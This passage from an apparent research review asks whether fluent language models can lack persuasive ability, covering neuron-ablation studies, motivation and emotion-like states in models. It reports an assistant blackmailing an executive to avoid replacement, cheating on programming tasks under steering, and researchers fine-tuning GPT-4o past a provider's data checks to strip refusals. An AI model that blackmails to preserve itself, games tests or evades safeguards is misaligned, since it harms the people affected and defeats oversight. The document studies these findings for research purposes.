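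A likely reason is that false-belief stories require the same tracking. To predict where Tom will look, a model has to track the bowl and the drawer as well as what Tom saw. The stories about outdated timetables and photographs also contrast an old state with a new one, so they should cancel out some of this, but apparently not all of it.

Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude only that theory of mind and pragmatics appear to share some parts. If so, weakening a model's theory of mind would also weaken its pragmatics. A model that misses irony and hints would be a poor translator of dialogue and a frustrating assistant, even if its grammar were perfect.

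Two of the researchers who claimed to have found theory-of-mind units later co-wrote a study that cast doubt on that claim. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 11 language models and five models that also handle images. They searched for theory-of-mind units by comparing ten false-belief stories with ten about outdated photographs, and for mathematics units by comparing hard sums with easy ones. Then they ablated the top 1%, the bottom 1% or a random 1% of units.

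Removing the supposed theory-of-mind units did not hurt performance on theory-of-mind tests significantly more than removing the other units did. On all three tests, removing the units identified with arithmetic problems did more damage than removing the units identified with stories about beliefs.

Ten stories of each type may have been too few, and Jamaa and colleagues recommend using a wider range. Comparing hard and easy sums may also have identified units with a more general role than arithmetic. In people, difficult sums activate the multiple demand network, which also supports logic, memory and other demanding tasks. If a model uses the identified units for difficult problems of any kind, they would also help it follow a long conversation about who knows what, and theory of mind and mathematics would appear to rely on the same units.

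Jamaa and colleagues' scoring method may have added to the problem. Their models had to write out a choice, whereas Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model assigned to each option. A damaged model that could no longer follow the answering instructions would lose marks on the first method even if it could still predict where Tom would look.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, searched for the parameters, rather than units, that most affected answers to theory-of-mind questions, and excluded those that mattered most for predicting ordinary text. Changing as few as 0.001% of the parameters, about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced theory-of-mind scores but made predictions of ordinary text only slightly worse. Random changes did not sharply reduce theory-of-mind scores.

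Most of the models that Wu and colleagues altered also did worse on MMLU, a broad exam in school and professional subjects, and had more trouble copying text they had just read. Their impairment was therefore broader than it first appeared, when they seemed fluent but weak in social understanding. The sensitive parameters affect how a model keeps track of word positions. A model that confuses the order of events will make mistakes about who saw what, no matter how much it has learned about minds.

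In models that handle word order differently, Wu and colleagues found no set of parameters with the same effect, and one model improved at theory of mind after the change. A developer who checked for side effects only by measuring how well the altered model predicted text would have missed most of the damage.

### A test across four kinds of task

Han and colleagues have produced the best evidence so far that models specialise. They gave six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Models had improved enough by then for the study to include the social tasks that Hanna and colleagues left out. The models' average accuracy was between 81% and 85% in each of the four domains.

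The tasks came in pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. In one social example, a character either takes credit for something or helps with a flat tyre, and the model has to predict anger or gratitude. The researchers estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying how much its activation changed between the two versions by how strongly the answer depended on that activation. If a neuron's activation changes by 2, and each unit of change shifts the answer's score by 0.3, its importance is 0.6. A neuron whose activation is very large but the same in both versions scores zero, which addresses much of Hanna's complaint about localizers.

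The researchers compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When a clustering program grouped the tasks by overlap alone, its groups largely matched the four domains.

Next they took the neurons that mattered for one task, replaced their activations with those from the alternative version of the problem, and measured how much accuracy dropped on every other task.

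| Neurons disabled | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Language separated most cleanly from the other abilities. Han and colleagues read the damaged models' output and found that disabling language neurons caused grammatical errors but largely preserved the reasoning, while disabling neurons for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. This double dissociation between grammar and physical reasoning suggests that a model can still write well after losing at least some other abilities.

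The researchers tested whether shared vocabulary could explain the grouping, since social problems mention people and feelings while physical ones mention objects and materials. They ran the same analysis on GPT-2, an older and much weaker model that can represent the meanings of such words but can't solve the reasoning problems. Its neurons showed a division between language and everything else, but not between the three kinds of reasoning. Direct controls for similarity of meaning also suggested that vocabulary doesn't explain the grouping.

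The social result matters most here, and it is the weakest of the four. A drop of 7.9% from a starting accuracy between 81% and 85% leaves the model in the mid-70s, so it would make more mistakes about people but still get most of the questions right. The effect may be weak because the social tasks have less in common with one another than the grammar tasks do, or because other neurons can perform much of the same function. Disabling the important neurons for many social tasks at once might do more damage, both to the model's social reasoning and to its other abilities.

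How importance is measured could also affect the result. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real? (2026)* describes a search for Chinese and English neurons in 17 models. Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but ablating the English neurons reliably hurt English more in only five. Which language could be localized, and how cleanly, depended on the measure of importance. Social neurons may be no easier to localize than English ones. However, Han and colleagues report similar results with several ways of disabling neurons and several cut-offs for selecting them, which makes their general pattern more credible than any single number in it.

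These findings weaken the argument that human evidence does not transfer to language models, since the six models, trained mainly to predict text, appear to have developed some separation of their own.

Brains may specialise to save energy. The brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, and giving each kind of task its own small set of neurons lets the rest stay inactive. But a language model's training does not penalise it for having many active neurons. Han and colleagues therefore suggest that specialisation may be a general feature of how intelligent systems organise themselves. If different kinds of problem call for different calculations, people and models share a cause of specialisation.

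Brains and models differ in how these networks are laid out. In the brain, the networks occupy distinct areas, so a stroke can destroy much of one and spare another. In the models, the neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle and later layers, with some language neurons in the early layers as well, so there is no separate social region that could be damaged by accident. To target social skill alone, a developer would have to find the social neurons one by one, and there is still little evidence that anyone can do this reliably.

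### From test questions to persuasion

None of these experiments measures persuasion. Their social tests consist of questions, usually multiple-choice, about what a character believes, feels or means. To persuade the baker to support the charge on cars, a model would also have to find out about her van and choose an argument that addresses her worry. Losing 8% of its accuracy on questions about anger and gratitude might make the model fail at this, or it might make no noticeable difference.

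A fairly simple experiment could test this. Researchers could prepare three versions of one model: the original, one with its social neurons disabled, and one with the same number of other neurons disabled. Each version would try to persuade 1,000 residents to support the charge, while a fourth group of residents talked about cooking. Other readers would rate the prose without knowing which version wrote it.

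If the original raised support by 5 percentage points, the version without social neurons by 2, and the third version by 5, and all three wrote equally well, that would be direct evidence that a model can lose persuasiveness and stay fluent. If both damaged versions raised support by only 2 points, the loss would come from damage in general, and the social neurons would have no special role. If all three raised it by 5, either the model could still understand the residents using its remaining neurons, or most of the persuasive effect would come from the facts.

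## Motivation and the difference between ability and attempt

A model could have every neuron it needs for social skill and still persuade nobody because it doesn't try. Similarly, a person may write well and know exactly what would win over her colleagues, yet let a bad plan go through because she doesn't care enough to argue. Judging her social skill by how many arguments she won would wrongly suggest that she couldn't read people.

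Keysers and Gazzola, in *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy*, distinguish how well a person can empathise from how readily they do it, which they call propensity. The same distinction applies to persuasion. If low motivation reduces someone's propensity to persuade, their social and verbal performance will differ even though they have both skills.

### Motivation in people

Chevallier, Kohls and colleagues (2012), in *The Social Motivation Theory of Autism*, argue that autistic people have a weaker drive to attend to others, enjoy their company and keep their good opinion. They cite evidence that autistic people are less likely to present themselves strategically to convince a particular audience, a behavior close to persuasion. In another experiment, autistic children gave an adult's drawing much the same rating whether or not the adult was there to hear it.

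Some of these difficulties shrink when a researcher asks for the skill directly. The eye movements of some autistic adults suggest that they don't spontaneously track a character's false belief, but they do as well as other adults when asked about it in words. Autistic children who rarely follow another person's gaze will do so if it helps them solve a task. Chevallier and colleagues conclude that the underlying ability may be better preserved than psychologists had thought.

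In their theory, a child who pays little attention to people also gets less practice at understanding them, and so may grow up with less skill. Low motivation can therefore reduce how often someone uses an ability now and, over many years, the ability itself.

The theory has many critics. *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* sets out three objections by Jaswal and Akhtar: autistic people often say they want relationships, behaviour that looks uninterested can have other explanations, and social motivation depends partly on how others interpret and respond to a person's behaviour. For instance, someone who avoids eye contact may seem bored, so people stop striking up conversations with them. *Assessment of Social Connection among Autistic and Non-Autistic Adults* adds that some studies directly contradict the theory. Chevallier and colleagues had hoped that the hormone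 oxytocin would help by making social signals more noticeable, but several later studies found that it had no benefit or made things worse.

These objections are reasons not to infer what people want from what they do. They don't undermine the finding that an instruction can improve performance, though the instruction may work by making the task clearer rather than increasing motivation.

Paying people for accuracy tests motivation more directly. In *Gender Differences and Motivation in Empathic Accuracy*, Klein and Hodges asked college students to infer another person's thoughts and feelings. Women did better than men only if they had first answered questions about their sympathy for that person. When the researchers paid for accuracy, both sexes improved and the difference between them disappeared. Klein and Hodges attribute the original difference to motivation rather than to a simple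 difference in ability.

However, money had no significant effect in five other studies and reduced accuracy in a sixth. All six asked people to judge nonverbal cues. A possible reason is that people who try harder pay more attention to words, which helps only when the words contain the answer.

The best-known example of a gap between ability and propensity comes from research on psychopathy, a personality disorder that involves callousness and a lack of empathy. In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other people as they watched videos of hands touching or hurting each other. At first the offenders showed weaker activity in brain areas that respond when people have such experiences themselves. The difference became much smaller when the researchers asked everyone to feel with the people in the videos. UMCG (2013), the Dutch medical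 centre where Meffert worked, suggested that therapists might focus on getting patients to use the empathy they already have. *Reply* (Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola, 2014), a letter about the research, reports that studies of autism show a similar effect of instructions.

*An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (Decety, Chen and colleagues, 2013) found less improvement. The researchers showed 121 male prisoners pictures of painful accidents, such as a finger caught in a door. The 37 men with the highest psychopathy scores had typical brain responses when they imagined the accidents happening to themselves, but atypical ones when they imagined them happening to someone else. Imagining another person's accident is a less emotional task than feeling with that person, which may explain part of the conflict with Meffert's result. Some of these men may also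 lack the ability to empathize as well as the inclination.

Brain activity is also an indirect measure of empathy, so *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the usual interpretation of Meffert's scans somewhat speculative. Behavioural tests give that interpretation some support. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that people with strong psychopathic traits do about as well as others when a task explicitly requires them to take someone's perspective, but considerably worse when it doesn't.

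People with psychopathy can still be persuasive. Many use superficial charm to manipulate others, so a person who rarely empathizes with others may still be very willing to influence them. The studies show only that people can have a skill without using it. Researchers have not yet shown that this is why some articulate people persuade badly.

### Four counterparts in a model

Several things in a language model could do the work of motivation, and they don't all have the same effect.

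The training objective is the score that training is designed to improve. In pretraining, it rewards accurate predictions of text, whether or not anyone finds the text convincing. The objective resembles the slow effect in Chevallier's theory because it determines which skills the model practises. If training taught a model little about readers, the model could end up fluent but unable to persuade. But pretraining text includes sermons, sales letters and quarrels, and predicting them gives the model a good deal of practice. Developers can also reward persuasion directly in post-training, which makes models more persuasive.

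Once training ends, the training objective no longer acts on the model, and what the model attempts in a conversation depends partly on the prompt. If a city asks it to summarise both sides of the argument about a charge on cars, it will write a balanced account that may not change a reader's opinion. The same model will write a one-sided argument if the city asks for the strongest case for the charge.

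During post-training, developers teach models to refuse some requests, and this training can override the prompt. A model that refuses to argue for the charge will have almost no effect on opinion, however well it words its refusal.

Finally, a model might have some internal state that, like boredom in people, varies with the task and affects how much work the model puts into an answer. It might then try to persuade the baker, but only half-heartedly.

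A fluent model could be unpersuasive because of its training objective, an instruction, a refusal or a low-effort state. Only the training objective would leave it without the ability to persuade. The other three would leave the ability in place but reduce how often, or how fully, the model used it. Instructions and refusals clearly exist, but evidence is needed to show that models have a low-effort state that varies with the task.

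### Models' reports of their own motivation

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, looked for motivation in five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old. They wrote 1,305 tasks, ranging from explaining code to counting to a billion, and asked each model to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated it was to do each one. The models gave coding tasks high ratings and repetitive tasks low ones. When the researchers asked again, the two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.88.

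The models did the tasks in separate sessions, and another language model scored the results on seven qualities, such as completeness and attention to detail. Motivation ratings correlated with the average score at 0.33 to 0.41, depending on how and when the researchers asked for the rating. The ratings therefore account for 11% to 17% of the variation in that score.

The ratings also predicted choices. When a model had to choose between two tasks twice and picked the same one both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average. The researchers stopped the model before it did the chosen task, so its choice didn't commit it to any work.

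Next, the researchers added a sentence or two before each task. Some prefixes offered a $1,000 reward, threatened a punishment or gave encouragement. Others described the task as meaningless, or as so difficult that "there is no point in trying hard". The discouraging prefixes reliably lowered the models' ratings, effort and quality of work. The encouraging ones raised the ratings but improved the work in only some models. Threatening a loss of money worked better than promising a reward in every model except Llama.

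Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they have motivation, but say they aren't claiming it exists as an internal state. Much of what they found has a simpler explanation. People who write that a job is pointless often go on to do it badly, and a model trained to predict text could learn this association. The prefix about not trying hard is also close to an instruction, and post-training teaches models to follow instructions.

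The models' ratings of one task fit this explanation well. The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, although a chatbot can't do physical work such as walking dogs. The researchers also recruited 162 people to judge 60 of the tasks. Some judged how motivated a typical person would be, and their judgments correlated with the models' ratings at 0.47. The others judged how motivated an AI system would be, and they expected it to have little motivation to volunteer at the shelter. The models seem to have answered the shelter question largely as a person would.

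The correlation with quality may also partly reflect ability. Models often explained low ratings by saying that they couldn't do the task or that it was illegal or unethical. They would probably do such tasks poorly or refuse them, and the judge would then give a low score whether or not any state resembling motivation had affected the work.

Researchers could try to decide between the two explanations by looking inside the models. They could search for a pattern of activity that distinguishes tasks with discouraging prefixes from the same tasks without them. They could then check whether this pattern also predicts low effort on dull tasks with no wording about motivation, and whether suppressing it restores the effort. If both hold, the low effort would involve something more general than an association between certain words and poor work. Nahum and colleagues also suggest studying the models'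 internal workings.

Under either explanation, a discouraging conversation could make a fluent model argue badly. Suppose the baker starts by writing that chatbots never change her mind and this one needn't bother. If her words act like the discouraging prefixes, the model may send a few generic sentences about clean air even though it could have asked about her van. This is a guess, because none of the seven scores measured whether a reader changed her mind.

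### How often models try to persuade

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measured attempts to persuade separately from their success. Its Attempt to Persuade Eval counts any message with the apparent goal of shaping someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. The test covers 600 statements in six categories, from harmless facts and opinions through controversial issues and conspiracy theories to plainly harmful acts such as violence and human trafficking.

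For each statement, the researchers instructed a model to persuade a user to believe it. GPT-4o played the user, who began by disagreeing, and the conversation usually lasted three rounds. A second copy of GPT-4o judged whether each of the persuader's messages attempted persuasion, and another program identified refusals. The judge agreed with the majority of three human researchers on 84% of a sample of messages that excluded obvious refusals.

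All ten models in the main comparison tried to persuade every time on harmless topics. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused on any of the controversial topics. So if a model like these is told to argue about a charge on cars and persuades no one, refusal is unlikely to be the reason.

The models differed much more on the harmful topics. Several refused almost every time, while Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion in around 30% of cases. GPT-4o refused between 9% and 39% of the time, depending on the type of harm, and usually attempted persuasion when it didn't refuse. Its overall attempt rate on these topics ranged from 56% to 74%, depending on which models played the judge and the user.

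Refusals also depended on how the researchers framed the request. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with the harmful acts, but in 59 of 100 cases it tried to persuade someone else to commit them. A model can therefore attempt persuasion far more often than it attempts a closely related task.

The models made attempts less often when conversations ran to ten rounds, as they drifted off the subject or began to flatter the user. A model could therefore do well in a single-message test and poorly in a long conversation, even though its ability was the same in both.

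The test is limited evidence about motivation. It measures how often models obey an instruction to persuade, not how often they would try without one. It also counts weak and determined attempts equally. When Kowal and colleagues asked the judge to grade the strength of attempts on a 100-point scale, the judge did hardly better than chance. The models tested as persuaders all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer models may have quite different refusal rates.

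### Telling reluctance from inability

A small example shows why success and attempts need separate measurements. Suppose the city runs 1,000 conversations with each of two models and measures residents' support for the charge on a 100-point scale. The first model tries to persuade in only 30% of conversations, but shifts attitudes by 10 points when it does. The second tries every time but shifts attitudes by only 3 points.

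| | Reluctant model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which it tries | 300 | 1,000 |
| Shift when it tries | 10 points | 3 points |
| Average shift over all conversations | 3 points | 3 points |
| Average shift if it always tried | 10 points | 3 points |

The models have equally small average effects, but the reluctant model's ability is intact, and a new prompt that got it to try every time could more than triple its effect. The city would miss this difference if it looked only at the average.

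The 10 points may overstate how far residents would move on average if the model tried with everyone, because it may have tried only with those who were easier to persuade. Suppose the 300 it tried with were all undecided, and the other 700 would have moved by just 2 points. The average across all 1,000 would then be 4.4 points. To measure that average, the city would have to make the model try with residents the city picks at random.

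### Reversing a lack of motivation

Much of human social motivation doesn't carry over to language models, which have no need for company, no oxytocin, and no mood for approval to improve. But evidence from models themselves shows that a model can have a skill and not use it. Human studies are mainly useful for deciding what to test. Researchers can change the incentive or the instruction, as Klein and Hodges did with payment, and see whether performance recovers.

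A gap caused by propensity is usually easier to close than one caused by ability, because the model has already learned the skill. A user can rewrite a prompt that gets in the way, and a little further training may be enough to stop a model from refusing. Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, using a method that got past the company's checks on training data. Attempts to persuade on harmful topics rose to between 93% and 100%, depending on the type of harm, and refusals almost disappeared. The researchers didn't measure whether the retrained model would have convinced real people, so the result shows that its reluctance was easy to remove but provides little evidence of how persuasive it is.

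If the weak model really lacked the skill, no change of prompt would make it persuasive. Someone would have to teach it what moves people, using examples or feedback from listeners, and it might learn only so much.

Refusals are a fragile solution for a developer who wants a fluent model with little power to persuade. They may hold while the developer controls the model and prevents users from retraining it. Once the developer releases the model's weights, anyone with the hardware and some expertise can try to train the refusals away. A tester who wants to know whether such a model is unable to persuade should first train away its refusals, then measure how much its attempts at persuasion change people's opinions.

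## Affect and emotion-like states

A person may know how to persuade, want to do it, and still fail because of how she feels. Panic can make her forget her best argument, and irritation can make her snap at a colleague whose vote she needs. Affect, which covers emotion and mood, also helps people deal with others. Her own feelings may guide her choices, as when she feels uneasy because she is about to push too hard. She may also notice or share what other people feel and adjust what she says.

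### Gut feelings

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed the somatic marker hypothesis to explain why some patients functioned poorly in social life despite adequate scores on standard tests. According to *Decision Making Profile of Positive and Negative Anticipatory Skin Conductance Responders*, these patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low at the front of the brain. Damasio thought they could no longer use emotional signals from the body. In healthy people, a situation that once turned out badly becomes linked to a bodily reaction, such as a faster heartbeat. In a similar situation, this link triggers the same type of emotion and steers the person away. *Unconscious knowledge* calls this a scientific way of describing a gut feeling.

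Much of the evidence comes from a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task. Players choose cards from four decks without knowing what each deck pays. Every card in the two bad decks pays 100, but the losses come to 1,250 over ten cards, leaving the player 250 down. Cards in the two good decks pay only 50, but their losses are small enough to leave the player ahead. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* reports that healthy players gradually moved to the good decks, while the patients kept preferring the bad ones. *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control* notes that the electrical activity of healthy players' skin also changes before they take a card from a risky deck.

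Maia and McClelland (2004) and Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) criticise this evidence. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* summarises the objections that players may simply work out which decks pay best, that the emotion may come after the choice, and that healthy players vary a good deal in their strategies. Defenders answer that other kinds of data support the hypothesis, and that the critics seem to assume gut feelings must be unconscious or must replace reasoning. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* is harsher, and calls the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in emotion "rather overwhelming".

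A language model has no heartbeat or skin, so this dispute affects how much the lack of a body matters. If players can work out which decks are good from their wins and losses, a system without a body could do the same. Damasio's theory also leaves some room for such a system, because in what he calls the as-if body loop, the brain skips the bodily reaction and uses a stored link to the emotion instead. A model might learn something similar from text, although a person's stored link began with a bodily reaction.

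### Recognising feelings and sharing them

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone else feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling some of it oneself. A nurse may see that a patient is frightened without being frightened herself. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosophical review of research on AI systems, similarly distinguishes being in an emotional state from attributing one to someone else. An actor playing an injured man has to keep track of the character's pain but need not feel any himself.

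Affective empathy may make conversation easier. Someone who winces at a friend's embarrassment can change the subject without first working out what went wrong. But some people with psychopathy are charming and manipulative, which suggests that a person can persuade well with little affective empathy.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion-like states inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about characters feeling that emotion. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, dialogue and thoughts.

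The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. The resulting differences, one per unit, form the emotion's vector. If a unit's activation averages 5 in stories about desperation and 2 across all emotions, its entry in the "desperate" vector is 3. The researchers also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

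The vectors respond to what a situation means as well as to its wording. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, raising the stated number of milligrams from a safe dose to a dangerous one increased the activity of the "afraid" vector and reduced that of the "calm" vector.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple of a vector to the model's activations as it reads or writes. A strength of 0.05 means the addition was 5% of the typical size of the activations, and a negative strength means they subtracted the vector.

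In one test, the model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Steering the model with "blissful" while it read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering it with "hostile" lowered the score by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 would take an activity from winning half its comparisons with a rival to winning about 77%.

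The best-known result comes from a simulated company where the model plays Alex, an email assistant. Alex learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72%, and steering away from "calm" raised it to 66%. Steering towards "calm" or away from "desperate" reduced it to zero. These figures come from one scenario and an early version of the model. The researchers couldn't use the final version because it too often recognised the scenario as a test.

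Moderate steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Blackmail is coercion rather than persuasion, but the result shows how a state resembling anger could ruin a strategy that depends on another person's reactions.

Steering can also change a model's behaviour without a clear sign in its writing. In programming tasks that the model couldn't complete honestly, it cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they added it. In one example, the steered model's reasoning contained no clear sign of desperation.

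The result most relevant to persuasion involves a user who believes that their paintings predict disasters. Normally the model disagreed politely and suggested ways to test the belief. When steered strongly towards "loving", it called the paintings a "profound gift" and did not try to change the user's mind. It resembled a kind person who writes well but finds it too hard to disagree. When steered away from "loving", the model disagreed more bluntly than normal, which might not have persuaded the user either.

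These effects also occur in models other than Claude. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed behaviour in all nine models tested, which had up to 3 billion parameters.

### What "functional emotions" means

Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has functional emotions, meaning that it expresses itself and behaves like a person under the influence of an emotion, and that internal representations of emotion concepts produce this behaviour. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

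Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests that most of the model's emotion representations come from pretraining. An angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one, so a model that represents anger can predict the letter better. Post-training then teaches the model to play an assistant, and the model fills in whatever the developers didn't specify from what it has learned about people. The summary compares it to a method actor. The emotion vectors were active in similar ways before and after post-training, which supports the idea that they come from pretraining. Post-training mainly made gloomy and reflective states stronger and playful or enthusiastic ones weaker.

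The emotion vectors in Claude seem to follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, so when the model tells a story, they track the emotions of the character who is speaking or acting. By contrast, a person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful email. Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a program to detect a lasting emotion in a speaker who wasn't showing it. It did far better than chance on dialogues like those it was trained on, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

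Emotion expressed earlier in a conversation still has an effect, because the model can use the earlier text. In one test, a user said that their marriage had been going either really well or really badly, then described the same anniversary party. In the model's later layers, the difference between the two versions carried over into the description of the party and was large just before the reply. So the model seems to rebuild the emotional state from the conversation as it goes along, although the researchers can't rule out a lasting state that their methods missed.

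The model uses one set of emotion vectors for whoever is speaking and another for the other party, and the two sets swap when the turn changes, so neither belongs to the assistant. Williams takes this as evidence that the states lack "mineness", the sense in which a person's pain is her own. The model also has no obvious counterpart to the human division between having a feeling and recognising one, because the vector that is active when it writes an angry reply is also active when it reads an angry message. Disabling that vector might damage both abilities.

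### Goldenberg and Gross's reply

Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that emotions have two functions and that the Claude study offers partial support for only the first. The first is to help people interpret situations through what psychologists call appraisal, in which people judge whether an event is new, whether it matters to them, whether they can control it and who caused it. The same event may therefore frighten one person and excite another.

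Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude interprets emotional situations flexibly. But they doubt that a consistent vector for each emotion is evidence of emotion, because a meta-analysis of human brain scans found no consistent, specific pattern of activity for each emotion. They think a stable "fear" vector looks more like knowledge of what fear means.

This objection is weaker than it seems. Averaging the activations from 1,200 stories produces a single vector for fear however much those activations vary, so the vectors can't show whether Claude's states are more uniform than a person's.

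The second function of emotion is to reorganise how a person thinks and acts. Fear narrows attention to the threat, speeds up decisions about it and makes alarming details easier to remember. Anger makes people readier to confront someone. These changes last longer than a reflex and fade once the situation is over. Goldenberg and Gross see nothing like this in Claude, where an emotion vector influences the next word much as any other feature of the text does. They don't think emotion requires a body, a face or conscious feeling. They count a frightened crowd as having a collective emotion because its members all turn towards the danger and decide faster, even though the crowd has no single body. They would also count a language model's emotion-like states as emotions if those states caused lasting changes in attention, processing speed and the kind of response it gives.

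They are right that the Claude study didn't demonstrate such changes, but they also claim that the changes don't occur, because the structure of the model's calculations is fixed. A fixed structure doesn't rule them out, because a transformer's attention heads draw on different parts of the text depending on the activations, which steering alters. And although a model spends the same amount of calculation on each word, it can write more or less reasoning before it commits to an answer.

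Another experiment, described by Williams, gives some reason to expect changes of this kind. A group led by Han (not the Han who compared four kinds of task) trained a small model to navigate a maze with good and bad squares. The researchers extracted a vector for reaching a bad square and added it while the model worked on unrelated problems. The model became less confident, refused more requests and got stuck in loops of self-doubt, repeatedly interrupting sound reasoning to start again. The vector seems to have changed how the model makes decisions, but Williams doesn't think the result shows the push towards pleasant things and away from unpleasant ones typical of real emotion.

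Steering also can't show that a state would last, because the researchers keep adding the vector. A better test would be to steer the model during one message, stop, and see whether its attention and choices remain different several messages later. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) uses some suitable measures from psychology, such as whether a model steered towards an emotion interprets an ambiguous situation in line with that emotion.

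### Whether persuasion needs an emotion of one's own

Suppose the baker tells the model that one more bill will put her out of business. To reply well, the model has to recognise that she is frightened, realise that an exemption for small firms would matter more to her than clean air, and say so kindly. It can do this without its own attention narrowing or its decisions speeding up. For a written reply, an accurate understanding of what motivates her and a readiness to use it should be enough.

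Emotion's effect on attention and motivation may matter more over a long conversation. A worried person keeps her fear in mind without trying to. A model has to retrieve it from earlier messages, which works only while they remain in its context window. In Kowal and colleagues' tests, models attempted persuasion less often when conversations ran to ten rounds. A lack of lasting motivation could explain this, but so could training that teaches models to be agreeable.

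Emotion can also make someone less persuasive, as Claude's outburst to the whole company suggests. So the second function is probably unnecessary for written persuasion, and a model without it might sometimes persuade better than a person who has it.

### Learning the words without the feelings

A more sceptical view is that models have learned only how emotion words relate to each other. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) raises this as an objection to her own position, which is that models have a limited but genuine emotional organisation. Human writing contains the relations among fear, anger, joy and shame, so a model that learns to predict it could pick them up without an "affective economy" of its own. Steering doesn't refute this objection, because a model uses the meanings of words to choose the next one, so changing those meanings will change what it writes.

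Sofroniew and colleagues found that the main dimension along which their emotion vectors differ matches human ratings of how pleasant emotions are, with a correlation of 0.81. They concede that a simple analysis of the emotion words might reveal a similar structure.

Zare says that better evidence would be a state that tracks the system's own history and circumstances and that human emotion concepts can't fully explain. One episode in the Claude study comes close. During a long programming session, the "desperate" vector became active when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens (units of text) of its limited budget. The model was facing a real shortage of its own. But people in stories also grow desperate as time or money runs out, so the model could have learned this reaction from stories.

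### Which human cases would carry over

On all of these views, a model represents emotion concepts, so it could lose the ability to recognise feelings. A model that couldn't tell that the baker was frightened would probably choose a worse argument, as a person would.

The articulate speaker who loses an argument through panic or anger is a harder case. If Sofroniew and colleagues are right, something similar could happen to a model, because a tense conversation could activate its representation of "desperate" or "angry" and lead it to choose bad tactics. Goldenberg and Gross could accept that a model would choose bad tactics, but would deny that narrowed attention or a lasting mood caused them. If models have learned only the relations among emotion words, they would argue like a panicking speaker only when the preceding text made such a speaker likely.

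On Damasio's theory, his patients are impaired because they lack emotional guidance. This is a problem for the original argument that evidence from these patients doesn't transfer to models because models have no affect. If good social choices depend on emotional guidance, a model without it might be well informed and still choose poorly. However, the patients' brains had come to rely on this guidance before losing it, whereas a model without affect never did. And if Damasio's critics are right that reasoning is enough, the lack of affect may do no harm.

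Removing the relevant vectors from a model would help decide this. Williams reports that Gilg and colleagues found a vector that tracked how much a model preferred each task. Steering the model by adding this vector changed its choices, but removing the vector barely changed them, so the model could evidently choose without it. In a larger model, steering had no effect.

### Steering and human listeners

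No experiment yet seems to have steered a model's emotion vectors and measured how well the model persuades people. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), people rated how emotional and how comprehensible text from emotion-steered models was, but not how persuasive it was.

The closest experiment is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They trained a vector that made a model seek a relationship with the user through humour, displays of emotion, talk about itself and claims of personal experience. They used it to make five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, from cold and formal to very warm. In a preliminary test with 297 people, steering changed how much the model sought a relationship but had little effect on how coherent its writing was.

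In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. On 100-point scales, people given the warmer versions found the model 7 points more engaging than people given the colder ones, and were 6 points sadder when conversations ended. They didn't find it more helpful. Moderate warmth worked best, and the warmest version put people off.

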